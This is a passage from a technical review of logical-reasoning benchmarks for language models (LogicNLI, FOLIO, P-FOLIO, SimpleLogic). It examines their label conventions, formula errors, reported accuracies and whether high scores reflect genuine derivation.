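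The direction of the search seems to matter, since a backward search meets no forks in ProntoQA. On 5-hop fictional questions, the backward system by Kazemi and colleagues had 37% higher label accuracy, in relative terms, than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Their system also splits each step into smaller tasks, so the direction may not account for the whole gain.

Testing whether models can look further ahead requires harder choices than ProntoQA offers. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Saparov co-wrote, measures difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to identify the right next step. Its problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800. The paper describes the earlier finding as a collapse in proof planning when several steps are available. That is too strong, because the model still completed more than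 half of its hardest proofs.

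## LogicNLI: seven logical operators and the paradox label

LogicNLI uses a much wider range of rules than ProntoQA, whose proofs repeat one kind of step and whose premises always determine the answer. Some of LogicNLI's premises contradict each other by design, so it has a fourth answer, "paradox", for statements that the premises both prove and disprove. Standard logic does not allow that answer alongside the other three, which affects how to interpret the benchmark's scores.

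### Facts, rules and a statement

NLI stands for natural language inference, an older task in which a model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In the main LogicNLI set, the first text is a list of 24 facts and rules, and the second is a short statement such as "Harold is grieving". The rules use seven logical operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Example of a rule |
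|---|---|---|
| ∧ | and | If someone is frightened and administrative, then he is federal |
| ∨ | or | Static or large people are clever |
| ¬ | not | Someone who is not good is always round |
| → | if ... then | If Trent is federal, then Trent is encouraging |
| ≡ | if and only if | Carlton is quaint if and only if Leona is polite |
| ∀ | all | All sticky people are open |
| ∃ | there is | If there is someone who is clever, then Bob is not good |

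Tian and colleagues count four of the seven operators in RuleTaker. Its rules lack "or", "if and only if" and conditions about whether someone of a certain kind exists.

Human editors corrected the grammar and varied the wording of the program's English, but they missed some oddities, such as a rule that begins "If there is nobody who is not not open".

### The four labels and "Harold is grieving"

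Let P be the premises and s the statement. P ⊢ s means s can be derived from P, and P ⊬ s means it can't. Each label depends on two searches, one for a derivation of s and one for a derivation of its negation, ¬s.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entailment | P ⊢ s and P ⊬ ¬s |
| Contradiction | P ⊬ s and P ⊢ ¬s |
| Neutral | P ⊬ s and P ⊬ ¬s |
| Paradox | P ⊢ s and P ⊢ ¬s |

An unproved statement is neutral and not false, because LogicNLI makes the open-world assumption.

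With its rules written as formulas, the proof that Harold is not grieving has these steps:

1. Harold is distinct, so there is someone who is distinct. By the rule ∃x Distinct(x) → Grieving(Alan), Alan is grieving.
2. By the rule Alive(Harold) ≡ Grieving(Alan), read from right to left, Harold is alive.
3. By the rule ∀x (Alive(x) → ¬Grieving(x) ∧ ¬Worrisome(x)), Harold is neither grieving nor worrisome.

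This establishes P ⊢ ¬s. The label "contradiction" also requires that "Harold is grieving" cannot be derived. It can't be, because the only conclusion about grieving in these rules concerns Alan.

### Rules that work in one direction

Tian and colleagues limit the benchmark to reasoning "from cause to effect", which excludes inferences such as modus tollens, where "if A then B" and "not B" imply "not A". In the same example, Alan is grieving, by step 1, and anyone alive is not grieving, so Alan can't be alive. This inference is valid in first-order logic, so the premises refute the statement "Alan is alive" and its label should be "contradiction".

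But the inference uses the rule in reverse. No rule in the example has "not alive" as its conclusion, so a reasoner that only moves from conditions to conclusions never reaches "Alan is not alive". It doesn't reach "Alan is alive" either, so it would treat the statement as neutral.

Tian and colleagues give no label for "Alan is alive", but the copy of the released data on Hugging Face contains similar cases. In one set of premises, Trent is wooden and anyone frightened is not wooden. By contraposition, Trent is not frightened, yet "Trent is frightened" is labeled neutral. Two other sets follow the same pattern. Alexis is sore and polite people are not sore, but "Alexis is not polite" is labeled neutral. Garrick is not outstanding, and a person is outstanding if and only if he is not disgusted, but "Garrick is not disgusted" is labeled neutral.

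Garrick's case is the most surprising, since "if and only if" normally lets you infer either side from the other. The program seems to turn it into two one-way rules, "outstanding people are not disgusted" and "people who are not disgusted are outstanding". Garrick is not known to meet the condition of either rule.

The program appears never to reverse a rule, judging from these labels and the phrase "from cause to effect", but Tian and colleagues don't describe its rules of inference in full. The file they released may also differ from the set they used in their experiments, because it is called LogicNLI_sim and they don't explain the name.

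### What follows from a contradiction

Trent's premises also lead to a paradox. One fact is that Lee is "existing" (the adjectives are random). One rule is that if anyone is existing or not federal, then Lee is wooden. Lee is existing, so he is wooden. Another rule is that wooden people are not existing, so Lee is not existing. The premises prove both "Lee is existing" and its negation, so the label is "self_contradiction", the data file's name for a paradox.

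In classical logic, this contradiction about Lee would prove every statement, a result called the principle of explosion. Since Lee is existing, "Lee is existing or Trent is frightened" is true. But Lee is also not existing, so by disjunctive syllogism Trent is frightened. The same argument proves that Trent is not frightened. In an example from *Qiana* (2026), premises that make Juliet both dead and alive also prove that Elvis is alive.

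If ⊢ has its classical meaning, every statement paired with Trent's premises is therefore a paradox, because both the statement and its negation follow. Yet this set of premises comes with twenty statements, five for each label, and another set of premises on Hugging Face has the same division.

The labels make sense only if ⊢ is narrower than classical entailment, under which contradictory premises prove every statement. Using rules in one direction only is narrow enough. The usual argument that a contradiction proves everything must first derive a statement such as "Lee is existing or Trent is frightened", and no rule has that as its conclusion. Tian and colleagues also assume that a statement and its negation are independent given the premises, which seems to mean that a proof of one does not settle whether the other has a proof.

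*Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) uses "paraconsistent" for logics that reject the principle of explosion, so that a contradiction does not entail every statement. In the paraconsistent logic studied in *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework* (2024), "p or q" and "not p" do not entail q, which blocks the last step of the argument about Trent. Tian and colleagues don't use a paraconsistent logic. Their restriction keeps the contradiction from spreading, but it also discards valid conclusions from consistent premises, such as the conclusion that Alan is not alive.

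A model can thus reason correctly by the standards of first-order logic and still get LogicNLI questions wrong. Fine-tuned models can learn the convention from 16,000 training examples, but a prompted model needs an explanation of it. The convention also affects *NL2LOGIC* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test translation from English into formulas and judges the translations by whether they lead to the right label. From a perfect translation of Trent's premises, a classical theorem prover could prove all twenty statements and their negations, so the score depends on the prover as well as on the translation.

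Other benchmarks treat contradictions differently. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open-weight models a five-step chain from X₀ to X₅, together with a premise that X₂ is false, and asked whether X₅ is true. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without special reasoning training scored almost zero, mostly because they followed the chain and answered "True". Under LogicNLI's one-way rules, "True" would be correct, because the chain leads to X₅ and nothing leads to its negation. Only X₂ would be a paradox. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt did not tell models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting premises, so a wrong answer may reflect how a model understood the labels.

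### The case for the paradox label

Tian and colleagues concede that paradoxes are uncommon in ordinary text, but they include the label because it requires a model to follow at least two lines of reasoning. With only the other three labels, a model that has derived "Harold is not grieving" can answer "contradiction" and stop. Adding the paradox label means it must also check whether "Harold is grieving" can be derived, which would change the answer to "paradox". They argue that this makes it harder for a model to succeed by picking up accidental links between wording and labels.

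The paradox label also completes the scheme, because two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. But a model could in principle learn to recognize paradoxes from surface features too, so the argument needs evidence. Tian and colleagues offer some, discussed below, from a version of the benchmark without the label.

### Accuracy, irrelevant sentences and longer derivations

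Tian and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model from 2019, to choose a label. They then ran four diagnostic tests. The figures are percentages.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main test set | 55.9 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| Relative loss of accuracy from 10 to 24 sentences | 24.6 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| Accuracy on 6 to 10 hops | 31.6 | 49.9 | 43.0 |
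| Traceability: every intermediate conclusion judged correctly | 9.3 | 53.1 | 28.6 |

Guessing gives 25%, and humans scored 77.5%. Nine students, four of them doctoral, supplied the answers to 500 questions, and Tian and colleagues counted a question as correct if one of the students got it right. This rule is generous, since if all nine had guessed on every question, at least one would have been right about 92% of the time. The actual score is lower, so probably only a few students answered each question. The students may also have lost marks for valid reasoning if they reversed rules. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a careful person can do.

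Fine-tuned models later passed it. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (Pirozelli, José and colleagues, 2023), the largest version of ALBERT reached 93.9% and RoBERTa reached 72.7%. Two large versions of DeBERTa stayed at exactly 25%, so the result depends heavily on the model and on how well the training goes.

Pirozelli and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers by freezing a fine-tuned RoBERTa and training only a small classifier on top of it for a different benchmark. RoBERTa fine-tuned on LogicNLI scored 69.4% on RuleTaker this way, compared with 99.4% for RoBERTa fine-tuned on RuleTaker itself and 50.0% for RoBERTa without fine-tuning. In the other direction, the RuleTaker version scored only 36.0% on LogicNLI. Some of this loss is expected because RuleTaker labels an unproved statement false, while LogicNLI labels it neutral.

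To test the effect of irrelevant sentences, Tian and colleagues kept the sentences that determine the label and removed the others two at a time, reducing the total from 24 to 10. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 68.3% with 24 sentences to 90.7% with 10, and BERT's rose from 55.9% to 76.3%. Much of the difficulty of the main set therefore lies in finding the relevant sentences.

The third test used longer derivations than the training set, which stops at 5 hops. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 53.7% at 6 hops and 45.0% at 8, and was 48.1% at 10. BERT scored about 30% at every length beyond 5, only slightly better than guessing. By contrast, RoBERTa lost almost no accuracy on RuleTaker when trained at depth 3 and tested at depth 5.

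Most of the loss in accuracy came at the first hop beyond the training range. This is odd, because accuracy should keep falling if each additional step brought a new chance of error. But the test texts also differ from the training texts in length. They have the same number of sentences but are about a third longer on average, so their sentences are longer and probably more complicated, which may explain part of the drop.

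### Traceability: does the model accept the steps of the proof?

These models return only a label, so Tian and colleagues tested whether they also label the intermediate conclusions of the reference proof as entailed. In Harold's example, these are "Alan is grieving" and "Harold is alive". A model that labels Harold's question correctly but labels "Harold is alive" neutral probably didn't use that proof to reach its answer.

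The test uses 6-hop questions that the model answers correctly, leaving out neutral ones because they have no proof. The researchers rewrite each intermediate conclusion as a positive statement with a suitable label, so "Bob is not good" becomes "Bob is good" with the label "contradiction". This keeps difficulties with the word "not" from affecting the results. The model then judges each statement as a separate question.

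RoBERTa answered 3,529 of the 6,039 questions correctly. Those questions had 21,728 intermediate conclusions, about six each. RoBERTa judged 87.6% of the conclusions correctly, but it got every conclusion right for only 53.1% of those questions. Tian and colleagues infer that nearly half of its correct answers don't follow human logic.

A model with an 87.6% chance of success on each of six independent judgments would get all six right about 45% of the time. RoBERTa did slightly better than that, so its failures could be scattered mistakes rather than a sign that it solved half the questions in an entirely different way.

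Even a perfect result would show only that the model's judgments are consistent with the proof when it considers each step separately, not that it used those steps to answer the original question. The stepwise ProofWriter model has a stronger guarantee because its answers come directly from the statements it has derived.

### With and without the paradox label

The three-label version of the benchmark, d-LogicNLI, omits paradoxes. Tian and colleagues compare the two versions to argue for the paradox label. The figures are again percentages, and "all steps" means that the model judged every intermediate conclusion correctly for a question it had answered correctly.

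| Model | Accuracy, three labels | Accuracy, four labels | All steps, three labels | All steps, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.1 | 55.9 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 80.7 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 53.1 |
| XLNet | 85.7 | 65.4 | 4.1 | 28.6 |

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all answer more questions correctly without the paradox label, but almost none of those correct answers come with a full set of correct steps. Tian and colleagues conclude that the three-label version doesn't give a model enough information to learn first-order reasoning. Training on four labels also helps RoBERTa with longer derivations, where it loses 26.9% of its accuracy beyond 5 hops instead of 40.0%. The label makes little difference to this loss for BERT and XLNet.

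The comparison is unconvincing because the two versions differ in more than the label. The three-label version has 15 sentences per question instead of 24 and 12,000 training questions instead of 16,000, and guessing on it is right a third of the time instead of a quarter.

The number of sentences probably explains most of RoBERTa's difference in accuracy. In the test with irrelevant sentences removed, RoBERTa scored 84.1% on four-label questions with 14 sentences and 83.4% on those with 16, both higher than its 80.7% on three-label questions with 15. BERT scored 71.2% and 67.1% on the same four-label questions, and 73.1% on the three-label ones. So the paradox label itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

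The difference in traceability is much larger and harder to dismiss, but 0.9% is strangely low. If RoBERTa judged intermediate conclusions as accurately as ordinary three-label test questions, it would get six in a row right about 28% of the time. Something about the traceability questions must have been particularly hard for it. The reason may be their length, since they are nearly twice as long as the three-label training questions but only about 40% longer than the four-label ones. The paper doesn't report accuracy on individual steps in the three-label version, which might have shown whether the model had trouble with the longer texts or had failed to learn the logic.

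### Results by operator

Tian and colleagues also built a separate test of 1,500 questions for each operator. Only "if ... then" and "if and only if" can support a derivation alone, so the other five tests combine the operator with "if ... then". All seven tests use three labels, so random guessing would be 33.3% accurate.

| Operator | Humans | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 88.9 | 58.9 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
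| or | 100 | 65.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 |
| not | 100 | 62.8 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| if ... then | 93.3 | 68.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| if and only if | 90.0 | 64.9 | 84.4 | 80.1 |
| all | 96.0 | 66.8 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
| there is | 88.0 | 76.9 | 99.3 | 98.3 |

Rules with "there is" were the hardest for people and the easiest for the models. Tian and colleagues point out that people have to go through all the information to see whether anyone meets the condition, and that the condition is easy to satisfy. With a dozen facts, someone usually meets it, so a model that always assumed this would often be right. RoBERTa's score of 99.3% therefore may not show that it searched for that person.

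"All" is ambiguous. "If all people are happy, then Ann is calm" requires everyone to be happy before anything follows about Ann, whereas "all happy people are calm" applies to each happy person separately. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models confuse the two. The first kind of rule is also a problem for the benchmark, because in first-order logic a list of facts about named people never proves anything about all people. Such a rule can apply only if the reader assumes that nobody else exists.

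Each model did better on all of these tests than on the main test, and Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that combining operators itself makes problems harder. The tests also had only three labels, which makes a correct guess more likely. Even with this advantage, RoBERTa's score for "not" was only 0.2 points above its score on the main test. Negation was the only operator that was much harder than the rest for RoBERTa and XLNet but easy for people.

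## FOLIO: first-order logic in human-written text

A program wrote LogicNLI's rules, which use seven logical operators, and paired the words at random. For FOLIO, Han and colleagues had students and researchers write short stories on subjects such as wild turkeys and office promotions, then translate each sentence into a logical formula. They spent 980 hours and produced 1,430 conclusions to judge against 487 sets of premises. The English is more natural than in the other four benchmarks, but the writers made mistakes that a generator does not. They sometimes left out facts that seemed obvious to them, and many of their formulas do not match the sentences they translate.

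### Stories from Wikipedia and stories from templates

For the 304 stories in the part called WikiLogic, the writers found topics by clicking Wikipedia's link to a random article and then made up premises and conclusions from scratch. Most of WikiLogic's 753 conclusions need between one and five premises.

Long arguments are hard to invent this way, so the other 183 stories, called HybLogic, began as templates built from syllogisms. In one syllogism, "All M are P" and "All S are M" imply "All S are P". Syllogisms come in 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. Han and colleagues chained valid forms, using the conclusion of one as a premise of the next, and added the connectives "and", "or" and "if". Writers then replaced the letters with things from real life. Most of HybLogic's 682 conclusions need five to eight premises.

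Such chains are easy to get wrong. The template printed in the FOLIO paper has these premises:

1. All M are P.
2. All S are M.
3. Everything is either an S or an A.
4. All A are B.
5. All D are B.
6. No C are B.
7. *a* is either a C or a P.

One conclusion is labeled True but should be labeled Unknown. The conclusion is that if *a* is exactly one of C and D, it cannot be exactly one of A and B. If *a* is an S, an M, a P, a D and a B, but neither an A nor a C, every premise holds. But *a* is then exactly one of C and D and also exactly one of A and B, so the conclusion is false.

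The mistake is probably due to a misprint, because the label would be right if premise 5 read "All D are C". If *a* were a C, it would not be a B, so it would not be an A. It would then have to be an S, and therefore an M and a P, but premise 7 rules out being both a C and a P. So *a* is not a C, and with the changed premise it is not a D either. The "if" part of the conclusion is therefore false, which makes the conditional true.

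FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker and 1,077 in LogicNLI. It also has 76 sentence-level logical forms, compared with 48 in RuleTaker and 30 in LogicNLI. A logical form is the pattern of "all", "not", "or" and so on that is left when the particular words are removed, so "All planes are empty" and "All squares are shapes" share a form. The count doesn't cover how sentences combine. HybLogic contributes only 25 of the 76 forms, but GPT-4 did much worse on its stories than on the rest of FOLIO.

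Reviewers found factual errors, bias or stereotypes in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote them. These rewrites explain some odd phrasing, such as "All science fiction that Dan knows comes from an imaginative process", which is easier to accept as true than the same claim about all science fiction.

### What the prover checks

Each premise and conclusion is paired with a first-order logic formula. A small theorem prover from a Stanford course uses the formulas to label each conclusion True, False or Unknown. Han and colleagues used it to check that the formulas were well formed and produced the intended labels.

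The prover takes only the formulas as input. If a formula leaves out half of a sentence, or adds something the sentence does not state, the prover can still return the label the writer expected. Only a human reader can check that the sentence and the formula mean the same thing.

### Why James might not be an employee

The HybLogic story about James requires more than modus ponens. Its premises are that some employees who are good at time management do not exercise every week, all employees who are good at time management are efficient, all efficient employees perform better than others, and all employees who perform better than others have more opportunities for promotion. The last premise is that James does not have more opportunities for promotion.

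The argument works backwards through the rules by modus tollens, the kind of inference that LogicNLI excludes. Modus ponens does not apply because no premise gives James a property that satisfies a rule's condition. James lacks the opportunities, so he does not perform better than others. He is therefore not efficient and not good at time management.

Of the three conclusions, the first is Unknown because the premises don't determine whether James exercises. The second joins two claims with "and", one of which is false. The third is a conditional whose "if" part is true and whose "then" part is false.

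All of this assumes that James is an employee, which no premise states. If he were a retired teacher, the rules about employees would not apply to him, and he could be excellent at managing his time without any prospect of promotion. Without the assumption, two of the labels change.

| Conclusion | Published label | Label from the premises alone | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| James exercises every week | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
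| James exercises every week and is good at time management | False | Unknown | Unknown |
| If James does not perform better than others, he exercises every week and is good at time management | False | Unknown | True |

GPT-4's answer for the second conclusion was marked wrong, but it is correct if the reader assumes nothing beyond the premises. Most people would assume that James is an employee, so the published labels are reasonable, but matching them takes a little common sense as well as deduction.

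### "Either paper or environment-friendly"

An ambiguous "or" can also change a label. In another FOLIO story, all paper is woodware, all woodware is dispensable, all dispensable things are environment-friendly, and "a worksheet is either paper or is environment-friendly". If the "or" is exclusive, the worksheet is not paper, because paper would also be environment-friendly. If the "or" is inclusive, we can't tell from these premises whether the worksheet is paper.

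If "either ... or" means exactly one of the two, the answer is False. Paper is woodware, so it is dispensable and therefore environment-friendly, which means a paper worksheet would be both paper and environment-friendly. If the phrase allows both, the worksheet could be paper, and the answer is Unknown.

The instructions for FOLIO's writers reserve "either ... or" for the exclusive meaning and leave a plain "or" for the reader to interpret from context. But Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) found in *LINC* that the formulas do not follow this rule consistently. The formula for "An animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" allows both, while the formula for "A man is either kind or evil" does not. A model that always reads "either" the same way will therefore disagree with some of the formulas.

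### GPT-4, students and 226 questions

These results are for FOLIO's test set, on which always answering "True" would score 38.5%. They date from 2022 to 2024, and recent models do much better.

| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 62.1 |
| GPT-4, no solved examples | 61.3 |
| GPT-4, eight solved examples | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, with a chain of thought | 68.9 |
| People without training in logic | 61.8 |
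| People trained in logic | 96.0 |

The untrained people were high school and community college students, and the trained ones were computer science students who knew first-order logic. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the untrained students. It did best on conclusions labeled True, with an implied accuracy of about 80%, compared with 54.0% on the others.

The test set has only 226 questions, so chance has a large effect on these scores. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is

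1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 226) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points either way. The real margin is wider, because FOLIO has about three questions per story, and a model that misreads one premise may get all three wrong. The gap between GPT-4 and the untrained students amounts to about five questions and means little.

The gap between the two kinds of story is much larger, with GPT-4 scoring 75.4% on Wikipedia stories and 53.1% on templated ones. Each kind makes up about half of the test questions, so the margins of error are 8 or 9 points, and the 22-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Random guessing would score 33.3%, although Han and colleagues describe 53.1% as slightly better than random.

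The FOLIO paper suggests that the templated stories are more complex and that GPT-4 may have seen text like the Wikipedia stories in training. The data cannot separate these explanations because the templated stories also need more premises. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored about the same on both, 60.7% and 63.5%, perhaps because it learned patterns that recur in the templates.

Han and colleagues also read the answers that GPT-4 got wrong. In about 65% of them, it failed to put together a chain of reasoning for a problem with many steps. Another 25% contained a wrong inference. In 5%, GPT-4 seems to have misunderstood a conclusion with a complicated sentence structure, and in the last 5% it used common sense as a shortcut. Much like InstructGPT on ProntoQA, GPT-4 therefore failed more often at finding the right sequence of steps than at carrying out individual steps.

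### When a prover does the deduction

Some methods, like the one Canoğlu and Qara used on ProofWriter questions, use the language model only to translate the text into formal logic and leave the deduction to a theorem prover. Han and colleagues tested two such methods with GPT-4 and reported accuracies of 78.1% for Logic-LM and 73.1% for LINC.

In LINC, the model translates each question ten times. The prover rejects any translation with a syntax error and labels the rest, and the most common label becomes the answer. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses one translation and falls back on the model's ordinary chain of thought if the prover cannot run it.

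LINC's prover makes no deductive errors, so the system's score depends mainly on how well the model translates English into formulas. With GPT-4, LINC scored 98.3% on a sample of ProofWriter questions, whose template sentences are easy to translate, but 72.5% on FOLIO. Most of that gap must come from the difficulty of the English, since a prover can handle long proofs.

Logic-LM's FOLIO score combines answers from a prover with answers from chain of thought. The prover could run GPT-4's formulas for 79.9% of the questions and gave the right label for 80.4% of those. Chain of thought answered the rest, about a fifth, without the prover. The overall score in the original paper was 78.9%, so chain of thought must have answered about 73% of its questions correctly.

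It is also unclear how much the prover helped GPT-4 on FOLIO. Pan and colleagues measured a gain of 8 points over chain-of-thought prompting, but Olausson and colleagues found that LINC did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting (72.5% against 75.3%), a difference well within chance. For StarCoder+, a much smaller model, LINC raised accuracy from 41.8% to 56.0%.

Translation tends to fail by leaving something out. In one story, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and Harry read the book "Walden". The expected label for "Harry is smarter than before" is True. GPT-4's formulas include that Harry read "Walden" but not that Harry is a person or that "Walden" is a book, so the prover could not apply the first rule and returned Uncertain, FOLIO's other name for Unknown.

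As a result, LINC answered Uncertain for 57% of the questions, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it found only 60% of the conclusions that are true or false, while chain of thought found 75%. A prover is therefore useful when a wrong True or False is worse than a missed one.

Han and colleagues' translation test gives further evidence that translating and deducing are separate skills. When GPT-4 translated the stories and a prover did the deduction, the score was 67.9% on the templated stories and 59.1% on the Wikipedia ones. When GPT-4 answered directly, it did better on the Wikipedia stories. The templated stories have longer arguments but simpler sentences. GPT-4 mistranslated the turkey story, for example, by writing "Eastern wild turkey" as a formula about an individual called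 "eastern", which did not fit its formulas for the other premises.

### Wrong formulas, wrong labels and a corrected release

Olausson and colleagues left out 22 of the 204 questions in FOLIO's validation set. In ten of these, the number of formulas did not match the number of premises. In eight, the formulas led to a different label from the published one, and four had unbalanced parentheses. LINC and chain-of-thought prompting, two very different methods, both failed on 21 of the remaining questions, and 16 of those turned out to be ambiguous or faulty.

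In a later and fuller audit, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 275 entries from the validation set, made up of 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. They found wrong formulas in 117 entries (42.5%). The error rate per sentence is lower, because a set of about six premises counts as wrong if any one of its sentences is wrong. They estimate that about 82% of the individual sentences have correct formulas.

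Inconsistent naming is a common fault. In a story about a student called Bonnie, the premises use the predicate "PerformOftenIn" for performing in talent shows, but the conclusion uses "Perform". A prover treats these as unrelated, so the premises have no bearing on the conclusion.

With the original formulas, the prover disagreed with 18% of the published labels, although the FOLIO project had checked its labels with a prover. Most of the disagreements came from errors in the formulas. Only 17 conclusions, or 8.4%, needed a new label. In about 2% of cases, the label depended on background knowledge missing from the story.

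Wrong formulas affect scores based on comparing a model's translation with the reference formula. Brunello and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, translated 50.9% of the entries correctly when judged by the original formulas and 74.2% when judged by the corrected ones. If a model answers in English, only wrong labels affect its score. Such a model would score about 92% on the validation set with its original labels if it reasoned perfectly.

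The trained students scored 96.0% on the test set, which suggests either that its labels are better or that the students made the same assumptions as the writers. The corrected release covers only the validation set. It provides new formulas and labels, marks 49 ambiguous entries and adds the missing background premise where a label needs one.

### P-FOLIO: proofs written by people

FOLIO originally had no step-by-step proofs, so researchers could score only a model's answer or its translation into first-order logic. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) added proofs in *P-FOLIO*, written by six annotators trained in logic. Each step states a conclusion, cites one or two premises or earlier steps, and names the rule of inference. A proof of six or more steps took about an hour to write on average. The longest proof has 20 steps, but only 4% have more than ten.

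One story is about the LaLaurie House, which is a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. The other premises are that no mansion houses are in urban areas, all skyscrapers are in urban areas, every creepy haunted house is a mansion house, and every terrifying Halloween building is a creepy haunted house. The conclusion, which is false, is that if the LaLaurie House is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, then it is not a mansion house.

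The annotators could not split the proof into cases, which is the obvious approach, or use proof by contradiction. The proof therefore replaces "terrifying Halloween building" with "creepy haunted house", giving "a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house", and then reduces this to "a creepy haunted house". The third and final step is to conclude that the LaLaurie House is a mansion house.

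The printed proof has 13 steps, and most of the rest show that the house is not a skyscraper. The proof needs this result only because "either ... or" is exclusive. If the phrase allowed both, the three steps would be enough to show that the conclusion is false. The proof also uses four steps to show that the house is not a skyscraper when one would do, since it has already shown that no creepy haunted house is a skyscraper. The number of steps in P-FOLIO is therefore the length of one person's proof and can be well above the minimum.

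GPT-4 answered most questions correctly when the human proof had up to five steps, about half when it had six to ten, and none when it had 16 or more. It got 65.2% of the answers right, but when Yu and colleagues read its reasoning, they found both a right answer and sound reasoning for only 58.2% of questions. Putting 60 solved examples with human proofs in the prompt raised the share of right answers to 80.6%.

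Judging a proof by hand has its own problems, as one of their examples of faulty reasoning shows. The question is whether Kate has not taken a selfie at the Sagrada Família. GPT-4 answered Uncertain, and the expected answer was True. The premises as printed are:

1. Anyone who has never left the United States has not been to Europe.
2. Anyone who has traveled to the Iberian Peninsula has been to Europe.
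3. Anyone who has visited Barcelona has traveled to the Iberian Peninsula.
4. Anyone who has taken a selfie at the church has visited Madrid.
5. If Kate has either taken the selfie or never left the United States, then she has not either visited Barcelona or never left the United States.

Kate could have taken the selfie, visited Madrid and never visited Barcelona without contradicting any of these premises. GPT-4's answer was therefore right, although its explanation misstated premise 5. The expected answer follows only if the reader knows that the church is in Barcelona. Taking the selfie would then mean that Kate was in Barcelona, outside the United States, which would contradict premise 5.

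*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) checked the human proofs with a solver. A language model translated each step into a formula, and the solver tested whether the step followed from the premises and earlier steps it cited. The release has written proofs for 871 of 1,434 problems. Nearly all of these 871 are labeled True or False, since there is nothing to derive when the answer is Unknown.

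The check needs formulas that support the label, but in 354 of the 763 problems with readable formulas and a True or False label (46%), they do not. Brunello and colleagues found a much lower rate, 18%, partly because they included conclusions labeled Unknown. A broken formula usually proves nothing, which gives Unknown, so it often matches that label by accident.

After further exclusions, 386 proofs remained, and 202 (52.3%) passed every check. Most failures were in the citations. Of the 1,305 steps the solver tested, 230 did not follow from what they cited, but 191 of those did follow from the full set of premises. The printed LaLaurie proof also cites a step that does not exist.

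The other 39 steps did not follow even from all the premises. Ansari and Liza traced 21 of them to bad reasoning by the annotator, 11 to the automatic translation and 7 to FOLIO's formulas. In one of the 21, according to a premise, a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that neither was true, but the premise only rules out both being true. Such mistakes make up less than 2% of the steps tested, so the annotators' reasoning is much more reliable than their citations. A grader that compares a model's citations with theirs could mark a complete proof wrong because it cites a premise the annotator forgot.

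## How a right answer can come without a derivation

Faulty formulas and labels in FOLIO can make a sound reasoner look bad. The opposite error also happens, because a model can give the right label without working out why it is right. Suppose a model scores 99% on RuleTaker and a researcher concludes that it can reason with facts and rules. The conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. A model can't get the labels right without deriving them from the premises.
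2. The test questions are typical of the problems that the benchmark's logic can express.
3. The model will use the same method on other questions.

If all three hold, the score measures an ability. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold. For example, a model might derive every answer in the test and still fail on harder theories that the generator almost never produces.

ProntoQA's distractor removes one shortcut to the label, and the sentence-removal test for RuleTaker and the traceability test for LogicNLI check for signs that a model relied on the proof. None of these checks shows what a model has learned when it scores almost perfectly on a large test.

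### One logic, two generators

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies how a model can answer correctly without a derivation. It uses SimpleLogic, a set of problems about one person, Alice, and 5 to 30 adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and there is no "not" or "or". The model has to decide whether the premises prove a further statement about Alice. Proofs have a depth of at most 6.

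Suppose that Alice is calm and kind. Suppose also that anyone brave and calm is quiet, anyone calm is happy, and anyone calm and kind is proud. These premises prove that Alice is happy and proud, but not that she is brave or quiet.

Zhang and colleagues generated such problems in two ways. Under "Rule-Priority", a program picks the facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. Under "Label-Priority", it first decides which adjectives will be true of Alice and then picks random facts and rules that fit. In the example, it would first decide that Alice is calm, kind, happy and proud but not brave or quiet, then avoid any rule that made her brave or quiet.

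Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic and differ only in how often they produce each one. The rules of logic are the same in both, so a model that had learned to apply them should do equally well on problems from either.

The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for each depth, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each collection. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out problems.

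| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

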